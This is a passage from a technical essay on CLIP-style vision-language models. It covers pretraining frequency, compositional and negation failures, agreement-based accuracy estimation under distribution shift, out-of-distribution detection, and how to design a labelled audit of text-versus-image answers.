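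Accuracy on a concept depends on more than the number of training pairs that contain it. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 pairs, accuracy is 27.5% after training on CC-3M but 61.3% after training on LAION-400M, even though each concept makes up a much smaller share of LAION-400M. The other pairs in a large collection must therefore help, perhaps because the model learns related concepts and better general features from them.

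The zebra-removal experiment is better evidence about absent concepts than the 51.8% accuracy on concepts with no pairs found in LAION, because its team searched for the relevant pairs and deleted them. The two results seem to conflict, but LAION may contain pairs for some of these concepts that the search missed. Udandarao and colleagues set the image tagger to avoid false matches, which makes it miss some real ones, and they left these concepts out of their main analysis because the counts are noisy. Accuracy could also be higher because a class name contains familiar words or because the test has only a few options.

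The trend could also arise because common things are easier to recognise. The researchers checked a related possibility, that common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million and trained a new model. Accuracy fell, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on entirely synthetic pairs. Overlap with the test images is therefore unlikely to explain the trend by itself, but these checks don't rule out that common things are easier to recognise.

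To test rare concepts, the same researchers collected 130,000 pictures of 290 of the least common ones, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet but 45.3% on this set. A larger model trained on carefully filtered data scored 83.4% and 71.9%, so the gap shrank from 30 points to under 12. Part of the remaining gap could be due to the difficulty of the task, since similar birds or aircraft are hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

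### Does frequency predict accuracy for a single class?

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that the accuracy of CLIP models on individual ImageNet classes is only weakly related to how often the classes appear in training, and less so than for ordinary classifiers. This is compatible with the findings of Udandarao's team, who averaged over many concepts with similar counts. Averaging can reveal a trend with frequency even when frequency predicts accuracy poorly for individual concepts.

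To find out why CLIP is less sensitive to class frequency, Wen and colleagues trained small models on ImageNet pictures with their original Flickr text. More descriptive captions reduced the effect of frequency, but CLIP was less affected than an ordinary classifier even when every caption was a template with a class name. The researchers attribute this second result to the training batches. A batch of 1,024 pairs contained only about 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a rare class did not compete with every common class at each step. When they gave an ordinary classifier a random subset of classes at each step, its predictions became about as unbiased as those of the template-trained CLIP.

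Despite this protection, CLIP models trained from scratch failed on classes cut to one example or none. A model with a frozen text encoder from an existing CLIP did much better, because that encoder already placed the names of those classes sensibly among the others. However, it had learned these positions from image-text pairs in its own training. In the same study's wider tests, a frozen RoBERTa encoder, which had learned only from text, made results worse. The benefit therefore seems to come more from earlier pairing with images than from knowledge of language, which fits GPT-2's failure to supply the name of an unpaired concept.

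### Frequency as noise

Bangachev and colleagues offer a statistical reason why rare items might be poorly represented. The noise that their model adds to each item's vector shrinks as training examples accumulate. When we estimate an average from n independent examples, the typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many examples halve it. If representations behave similarly, two models should agree on an item's neighbours roughly as follows, where f is the item's frequency and a and b are positive constants:

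agreement ≈ a − b/√f

One test compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words, using groups of 500 words with similar frequencies. The models agreed less on a word's ten nearest neighbours as words became rarer, and a straight line in 1/√f, where f is word frequency, fitted the decline well. The pattern remained when the test used only words that every model treats as a single token, or only one part of speech. Because the test compared only text models, it does not directly measure agreement between text and images.

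The formula also does not match the curve of CLIP's accuracy. Raising the count from 100 to 1,000 lowers 1/√f by 0.068, but raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only 0.022, so the gains should soon level off. Accuracy on CC-12M, however, kept rising by similar amounts.

Both curves could still have the same cause. Suppose a model recognises a concept once the noise is smaller than the concept's distance from its nearest competitor. A concept with a tenth of the distance then needs a hundred times as many training pairs. If the number of pairs needed is spread evenly across concepts on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000, every tenfold increase in pairs per concept brings another fifth of the concepts above the threshold. Accuracy would then rise with the logarithm of the number of pairs, even though the noise for each concept falls in inverse proportion to its square root.

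The adapter failed on zebras because nothing in its training had connected the classifier's representation of them to the language model's. Noise of the kind described above can't explain the failure, since both models were trained on plenty of zebra examples and each should have had a reliable representation.

### New combinations of familiar objects

No collection of pairs can cover every combination of objects, so it matters whether a model can combine what it has learned about each object. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked through COCO and Flickr for images and captions whose objects never all appeared together in any one of a model's training pairs. When CLIP searched for images using these captions, the right image was among the top ten results about as often as for familiar combinations.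 When it searched for captions using images, the results were slightly worse.

They could predict CLIP's success from how common each object was individually. They combined the frequencies f₁ to fₙ of the n objects using the geometric mean, (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n), which falls sharply if even one object is rare. For objects with counts of 1,000,000 and 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. They chose the geometric mean because finding a picture of two objects requires recognising both, so the probabilities of success should multiply. They concluded that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them.

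The test for novelty is lenient, though, because it requires only that the full set of objects never occurred together. CLIP may still have seen every pair of objects in the set. Between 89% and 98% of the images counted as new combinations, largely because photographs contain many background objects that captions leave out. CLIP can also retrieve the right result without recognising every object, if one or two are enough to bring that result into the top ten.

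Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a clearer negative effect. They measured how strongly two words go together in captions by their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the same log ratio used for an image and its text. If each word appears in 1 of 1,000 captions, chance alone would put them together in 1 of a million. If they actually appear together in 1 of 100,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is its natural log, 2.3. Because the ratio accounts for how often each word appears separately, a pair doesn't get a low PMI just because its words are rare.

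Researchers generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with something else, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to identify the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than for the 5% with the highest. Larger models narrowed the difference only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. The reported correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy must describe averages over groups of images, because with a difference of only 14 points, PMI could not predict individual answers that well.

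Generated pictures of odd pairings might be harder to recognise because the generator draws them badly. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted a picture of a second object into real ImageNet photographs, where it covered at most a tenth of the image. The difference between low and high PMI was still 10 points.

They interpret this as a failure to recognise objects independently of the objects around them. But the surroundings are also informative. A small blurred object next to a keyboard is more likely to be a computer mouse, and a model that uses this clue will do better on common pairings. Some of the gap could therefore come from familiar pairings helping recognition, not from unfamiliar ones harming it. Recognition depends on context either way, so the two studies differ mainly in how large an effect they measure. CLIP can handle combinations it has not seen, but it does better when the objects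 usually appear together.

The effect also appears in systems built on CLIP, such as LLaVA. LLaVA answered questions about images less accurately when the concepts in the question and answer rarely occur together in captions. When the concepts often occur together, it tended to answer "Yes" whether or not that was correct. An auditor who asks whether a picture of a protest shows violence could get a "Yes" partly because captions often mention protests and violence together.

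### Word order and negation

A caption can describe how objects are related as well as which objects are present. "A guard pushing a protester" and "a protester pushing a guard" contain the same words but describe different acts. In Winoground, a 2022 test, models must match images with captions that differ in this way. If a text encoder ignores word order, both captions have the same embedding, and the model can do no better than chance. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only which objects were present, and they warn that matching attributes to several objects may be harder to predict.

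CLIP's training barely penalizes ignoring word order, because the other captions in a batch are chosen at random. The model can pick "a guard pushing a protester" from a batch about beaches, cars and dogs using only the words "guard" and "protester". Suppose that 1 in 10 million captions is "a protester pushing a guard". A batch with 32,767 other captions then has about a 0.33% chance of containing it. When it does, an encoder that ignores order gives both captions the same score, which adds about log 2, or 0.69, to the loss for the original caption's image. Averaged over all batches, the increase is only 0.0023. For a caption such as "a woman riding a horse", whose reversal hardly anyone writes, the increase is practically zero.

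With unlimited data and training that reached the lowest possible loss, the model would still learn the difference between the two captions, because they accompany different pictures. In practice, other improvements reduce the loss much more.

The same argument applies to negation. The word "beach" is usually enough to match "a beach with no people" to its image, and a model that treats "people" as one of the caption's topics may even embed the caption closer to pictures of crowds.

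But negation also has a problem that even perfect training would not solve. Few photographs contain elephants, but people write "no elephants" only where they expected some, such as at an empty zoo enclosure. The ideal similarity depends on how often a text accompanies an image, so "no elephants" would have a high similarity to a photograph of the enclosure and a very low similarity to one of a kitchen, although it is true of both. An auditor therefore can't rely on similarity to a text such as "nobody is hurt" to check whether a picture shows an injury.

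### Unexpected counts and images that look alike to CLIP

Multimodal language models can also miscount when a picture contradicts what is usually true. VLMBias, a 2025 test, includes altered pictures, such as one of a chicken with three legs. According to Gideoni and colleagues, the VLMBias paper observed that models can rely more on the language model's general knowledge than on the picture.

A model can answer that a three-legged chicken has two legs even if its image encoder registers the extra leg. Suppose that two-legged chickens are 10,000 times as common as three-legged ones, and that the encoder's output is 100 times as likely for a picture with three legs as for one with two. The odds are still 100 to 1 in favour of two legs. With evidence this weak, "two" is a reasonable answer for ordinary photographs, but it fails on deliberately altered pictures because the usual odds no longer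 apply.

A different problem arises when the image encoder barely distinguishes two pictures. MMVP, a test from 2024, consists of questions about the differences between paired images whose embeddings are similar in CLIP but not in other models. CLIP's embeddings may still contain the difference. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, so their scores against a text could differ by as much as 0.14 if the text embedding pointed in exactly the right direction. That is well over the lead of about 0.05 that was decisive for "a diagram". But if captions rarely mention the difference, training does little to make text embeddings point that way.

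Gideoni and colleagues state that humans outperform vision-language models on Winoground and on counting unusual objects. They cite studies from 2022 and 2025, so the claim may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

They also tested whether poor agreement between vision and language could explain such failures. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in their image encoder, and measured how much each encoder's nearest neighbours overlapped with the language model's. Versions with higher agreement tended to do better on Winoground, VLMBias, MMVP and a test of simple geometry. On two tests of visual and spatial reasoning, the correlation between agreement and performance was close to zero. They take this as evidence that the correlation on the other four isn't explained by some encoders being better in general.

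That control is only partly convincing. If all 37 versions scored near chance on the reasoning tests, the correlation would be close to zero whatever the cause. Also, 26 of the encoders were fine-tuned from other models, some for narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks or reading chest X-rays. Such training could damage an encoder's general features, which would lower both its agreement with language and its scores. The team acknowledge they have not shown that improving agreement would reduce the failures.

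### Training on harder mismatches

If random captions are too easy to reject, one remedy is to add harder ones. In 2022 Yuksekgonul and co-authors, whom Gideoni and colleagues cite, showed that vision-language models can treat a caption as an unordered bag of words, and proposed a contrastive training method to reduce this. If every batch contained the reversed version of each caption, an encoder that ignored word order would incur the extra loss of 0.69 on every image, about 300 times the average extra loss in the earlier example.

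The model could avoid much of this penalty without learning how word order relates to pictures. Many reversed captions are absurd, such as "a horse riding a woman", so the text encoder could learn to recognise odd sentences and give them a low similarity to all images. It would then do well on any test whose wrong captions are equally odd, but it still couldn't tell whether the guard or the protester was doing the pushing. A better test uses two plausible captions and, for each, a picture that matches it but not the other caption.

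Experiments on unusual combinations of objects show that such improvements can be narrow. Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs with pasted objects. On new photographs edited in the same way, the accuracy gap between rare and common pairings was 1 point, compared with 10 points for the original model. On their generated images, accuracy depended on PMI almost as much as it did after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. They changed images instead of captions, so we can't infer from the result how well training on reversed captions would transfer. But both tests used rare pairings of objects, and the improvement still did not carry over from one to the other. A higher score on one test of word order would therefore be weak evidence that a model had also improved on negation or counting.

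## Can agreement show that it has stopped being reliable?

When a system starts to receive new kinds of pictures, its developer can usually collect plenty of them but rarely has the right answers. The developer can still count how often the system's answers to the text and image versions of an item differ. This count can reveal errors but can't rule them out, because two matching answers can both be wrong.

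### What disagreement shows without labels

Suppose every item has one right answer, the same for both versions. If the two answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong. So if they differ on a share d of the items, the error rates for text and images satisfy

e_text + e_image ≥ d

If the text answers and the image answers differ on a fraction d of items, at least one of the two sets has an error rate of d/2 or higher. For example, if they differ on 30% of items, at least one set is wrong on at least 15% of all items. But matching answers can both be right or both be wrong, so perfect agreement is compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%.

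For example, suppose a system answers yes or no to whether a scene shows an insult, once from a text description and once from an image. At first, each answer is wrong on 10% of items, and both are wrong on 5%. The system is then used in a region where people insult each other with a gesture it has never learned to interpret. It misjudges the gesture in both descriptions and images, so each answer is wrong on 40% of items, and both are wrong on 38%.

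| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 85% | 58% |
| Only the text answer right | 5% | 2% |
| Only the image answer right | 5% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 38% |
| Agreement | 90% | 96% |

The error rate has quadrupled, but agreement has risen. Among items where the answers match, the share that are right has fallen from 94% to 60%. If the errors after the shift had been independent, both answers would have been right on 36% of items and wrong on 16%, so agreement would have dropped to 52%. Agreement can reveal a shift only if the new errors in text and in images fall on different items.

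There is an upper limit on the image error rate if we know the text error rate on the same items. Whenever an image answer is wrong, either the text answer is wrong too or the two answers differ, so

e_image ≤ e_text + d

After the shift, this gives a limit of 40% + 4% = 44%, which is correct. A developer who used the text error rate from before the shift would get a limit of 14%, below the true rate of 40%. Good text results therefore carry over to images only if they were measured on the new material.

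### Agreement between separately trained models

Agreement can predict accuracy under shift when it is measured between separate models on the same inputs. Miller and co-authors found that, across many models, accuracy on shifted images often rises almost linearly with accuracy on the original images. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) later found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that nearly the same line relates how often pairs of models agree on the shifted images to how often they agree on the originals.

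They first apply the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two relations are then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on original data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on original data) + b

We can measure agreement without labels, so we can estimate a and b from unlabelled images and use them to predict accuracy. For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, agreement among 50 ImageNet models gave a = 0.972 and b = −0.274. For a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, and 0.972 × 0.674 − 0.274 is 0.382, which corresponds to 64.9% accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The line Baek and colleagues fitted using labels gives 62.9%.

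The table compares a refined version of this method with simply using a model's agreement with other models as an estimate of its accuracy. R² measures how closely the agreement of different pairs follows a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The errors are in percentage points.

| Shifted data | R² of agreement | Error of the line method | Error of raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
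| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

Agreement can partly show when it has stopped being reliable. On the last two datasets, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely, so an engineer could have seen from agreement alone that the estimates were doubtful. But this pattern has only been observed, not proven, and it has exceptions. On another set of new photographs, CIFAR-10.2, agreement had an R² of 0.996, but its slope differed significantly from the slope for accuracy, and the average error was 3.9 points. For random forests and other classifiers that are not neural networks, the two lines generally did not match.

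The refined version also shows what would go wrong in our example. For any two models, it sets the average of their probit accuracies on shifted data equal to

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) + a × [average Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(original agreement)]

Suppose we treat the text and image answers as two models. Accuracy and agreement were both 90% before the shift, so the bracket is zero and the estimated accuracy is 96% whatever the slope, while the true accuracy is 60%. Baek and colleagues did not design the method for this use, and it needs at least three models, but the example shows how much it depends on the models making different errors.

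### When models share an encoder

Models built on the same pre-trained encoder are more likely to share errors. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by training many linear classifiers on CLIP's frozen image embeddings. The classifiers differed in one of three ways: their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or which 10% of the data they received.

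Agreement followed a straight line in all three cases, but that line matched the one for accuracy only when the classifiers differed in their random starting weights. In the other two cases, the classifiers agreed almost as often on shifted images as on the originals, even though they had become less accurate. On CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions, the average error of the accuracy estimates, relative to the true accuracy, was 14.6% with random starting weights, 37.0% with different data orders and 35.9% with different subsets. Checking whether agreement followed a straight line would not have revealed the problem.

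The estimates were often good when the classifiers were suitably varied. The relative error was 2.0% on CIFAR-10.1 and 8.4% on ImageNet-V2, where a method based on each model's own confidence did better, at 3.0%. These results exclude shifts where agreement did not closely follow a line. According to the paper, the method is also unreliable for different pre-trained models used zero-shot. An auditor would most naturally use CLIP and similar models this way.

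Both studies compare classifiers on identical inputs, so they do not test agreement between one system's answers to text and its answers to images. In a multimodal language model, the same language model produces both kinds of answer. I expect this to cause shared errors, as a shared encoder does, but how many would have to be measured.

### How independent is a second contrastive model?

An auditor could instead check CLIP against a contrastive model with its own encoders and training data. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such a model is fully independent. The paper compares OpenAI's CLIP models with a CLIP trained on LAION-400M and with two other contrastive models, SigLIP and FLAVA.

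For each pair of models, Gupta and colleagues took photographs of pets, centred both sets of image embeddings, and computed the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that best maps one set onto the other. Applying this matrix raised the similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same photograph from near zero to between about 0.8 and 0.9. It also brought the models' text embeddings much closer together, although they had fitted it only on images. Photographs from 10 to 15 classes were enough to compute the matrix, and one fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, which contains other kinds of objects.

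A rotation preserves all similarities within a model. If a rotation matched two models' embeddings exactly, both would rank the captions for every image in the same order, and comparing the models would reveal no errors.

Gupta and colleagues also explain why separate models might end up so similar. As derived earlier, a perfectly trained model scores a pair by how much more often its image and text occur together than chance would predict. They prove that such models, trained on differently filtered collections, reach the same scores up to a constant if texts are filtered independently of their images and images independently of their texts. Both models would then make the same mistake about the cow on a beach. An auditor should also check whether one model was used to select the other's training pairs, which would make them even less independent.

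However, the similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 probably overstates the match. After rotating the embeddings, the researchers add the second model's mean embedding, which alone produces a high similarity. The average similarity of 0.47 between COCO photographs in CLIP implies a mean embedding of length 0.69, so mapping every photograph to the mean would give an average similarity of 0.69. Pet photographs are more alike, so their figure would probably be higher. The results on matching classes are better evidence, because they hardly changed when the team skipped the centring.

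Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.9 are still about 26 degrees apart, and a lead of 0.05 in similarity can decide a classification. Two models whose embeddings are this similar can therefore disagree on many close classifications. The study did not measure how often the models make the same mistakes, which matters most for an audit.

Studies of language models have found that their errors often coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models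 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing the vote with the best model is slightly unfair to the vote, since an auditor without labels wouldn't know which model was best.

Rising agreement between models does not necessarily mean rising error. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds that excess agreement was 0.056 for two 2024 models and 0.178 for two 2026 models, but agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor.

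The auditor can use a labelled sample to measure whether a second model's errors are independent of the first's. If each model is wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on the same 8%, the second model reveals only a fifth of the first one's errors.

### Detecting pictures outside a list of classes

Instead of comparing answers, a detector gives each incoming picture a score and flags those below a threshold. One of the simplest scores for CLIP is maximum concept matching, which Ming and co-authors proposed in 2022. It is the highest probability in zero-shot classification:

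S(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here sₖ is the similarity between the picture and class k on the user's list, and τ is the temperature. A low score means no class stands out.

This score can be high for a picture that belongs to none of the classes, as long as one fits much better than the rest. NegLabel, a 2024 method by Jiang and co-authors, therefore adds negative labels, which are words chosen from a large vocabulary because they are far from the user's classes. If nₘ is the picture's similarity to negative label m, the score becomes

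S(x) = Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / [Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) + Σₘ exp(nₘ/τ)]

Suppose the user's classes are "dog" and "cat", and the temperature is 0.01. The first four columns of numbers below are assumed similarities, and the last three are the resulting scores.

| Picture | "dog" | "cat" | "soup" | "wolf" | Concept matching | Negative label "soup" | Negative labels "soup" and "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
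| Dog | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Wolf | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.9991 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Bowl of soup | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The negative label "soup" exposes an image of soup but not one of a wolf. The label "wolf" would expose the wolf, but a procedure that selects words far from "dog" might well leave that label out.

In *Enhanced OoD Detection through Cross-Modal Alignment of Multi-Modal Representations*, Kim and Hwang (2025) tested these scores with ImageNet's classes as the list. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the pictures that belonged to the list, then measured what share of other pictures it wrongly accepted. A detector that scored pictures at random would accept 95% of those too. The distant pictures came from four collections, including one of plants and animals and one of textures, and the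 similar pictures came from two collections that are harder to tell apart from ImageNet's classes.

| Method | Distant pictures wrongly accepted | Similar pictures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching | 43.6% | 83.8% |
| Negative labels | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Negative labels, CLIP fine-tuned with its usual loss | 26.4% | 63.7% |
| Negative labels, CLIP fine-tuned with Kim and Hwang's loss | 19.9% | 56.3% |
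| Image encoder fine-tuned without text | 49.7% | 54.8% |

Kim and Hwang's loss pushes images and texts apart slightly less than the usual loss does, and they attribute the improvement to a smaller modality gap between ImageNet's pictures and class names. The fairest comparison is with the usual loss, because models trained with either loss learned from all of ImageNet's labelled pictures, while the first two methods used none.

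Text helped much less with similar pictures, and the best result on those came from a model that used no text. An audit of moral judgements would probably include many such cases, since a picture of someone borrowing a coat can look almost identical to one of someone stealing it.

Most flags can also be false alarms when unlisted pictures are rare. Suppose 1% of incoming pictures are unlisted, and the detector performs as negative labels did on distant pictures. It flags 72% of the unlisted pictures (0.72% of all pictures) and 5% of the listed ones (4.95% of all pictures), so only about one flag in eight is correct.

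### What "out of distribution" means for these detectors

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define out-of-distribution detection with CLIP as finding samples that belong to none of the classes the user has listed. They stress that this is unrelated to the distribution of CLIP's training data or to how well CLIP generalises, so despite its name, the task does not test whether CLIP is dealing with unfamiliar material.

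If the list of labels contains only "dog" and "cat", a photograph of a bicycle is out of distribution, even though CLIP was trained on many pictures of bicycles. If the labels are "fracture" and "no fracture", every X-ray of a bone is in distribution, even if CLIP has hardly learned to interpret X-rays. Negative labels work best when the encoder has already learned the unlisted object, because the image's embedding must be close to that of some other word. They help least with objects that neither encoder has learned.

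The usual tests don't reveal this limitation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* that the supposedly unknown categories in these tests often appeared in CLIP's training data. This can inflate the results, so they recommend testing on specialised material such as pathology slides and satellite images.

A detector can also raise false alarms when only the style of the pictures changes. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) tested ViLU, a method that estimates how likely CLIP is to be wrong, on the renditions in ImageNet-R. CLIP can remain accurate on such pictures, but ViLU's scores became much less reliable because it did not distinguish a new style from a new kind of object.

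Distance from labelled examples is closer to what an auditor needs. In *GP-Adapter* (2026), Saito, Ogata and Hiroi start with 1 to 16 labelled pictures per class and use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its examples. With a single example at distance r, the uncertainty of its image component is proportional to

1 − exp(−r²/θ²)

where θ sets how quickly the influence of an example fades. The value is about 0.01 at a tenth of θ and 0.63 at θ. A high value shows that a picture lies far from the examples, but a low value doesn't show that the system judges it correctly. A picture of the unfamiliar gesture could lie very close to pictures of a friendly wave.

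### How to design a defensible audit

The auditor needs a labelled random sample from each new domain, such as a new region, language, camera or style of picture. The sample must include items on which the text and image answers match, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss most of the errors. In the example after the shift, 1,000 items would contain 40 disagreements and 380 items on which both answers were wrong. A random sample of 50 would contain about 19 items with both answers wrong, enough to reveal the problem. Detectors and item-level agreement scores, as in *Great Models Think Alike* (2023), can suggest further items to label, but the auditor should analyse those items separately because they are not representative.

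For moral questions, the labels have to come from people, who may disagree. An auditor could have a panel judge the text and image versions separately, and count the system's answer as right or wrong only where a clear majority gives the same verdict on both. The auditor could report the remaining items separately, comparing the spread of the system's answers with the spread of the panel's.

Results should include how often both answers were right, only one was right, and both were wrong. A single summary measure can hide the change even if it uses labels. In the example, when the text answer was right, the image answer was also right 94% of the time before the shift and 97% after it. This measure improved because it leaves out items with wrong text answers, which were four times as common after the shift.

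Comparisons within one modality help explain disagreements between text and images. The auditor can ask the same question about two paraphrases of a text and about two pictures of the same situation. Suppose the answers match for 97% of the paraphrases, 80% of the picture pairs and 79% of the text-image pairs. Most of the disagreement between text and images probably comes from unstable answers to pictures. If the answers for picture pairs also matched 97% of the time, the change of modality would be the more likely cause.

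A threshold for similarity or for a detector's score should come from labelled material in the new domain. The auditor can set it on one part of the sample and measure its errors on the rest, since a threshold tends to look better on the items used to choose it. Setting a threshold takes more labels than detecting a large rise in errors. With 40 pictures, a threshold that rejects the lowest-scoring 5% depends on only two pictures, so a few hundred would be safer.
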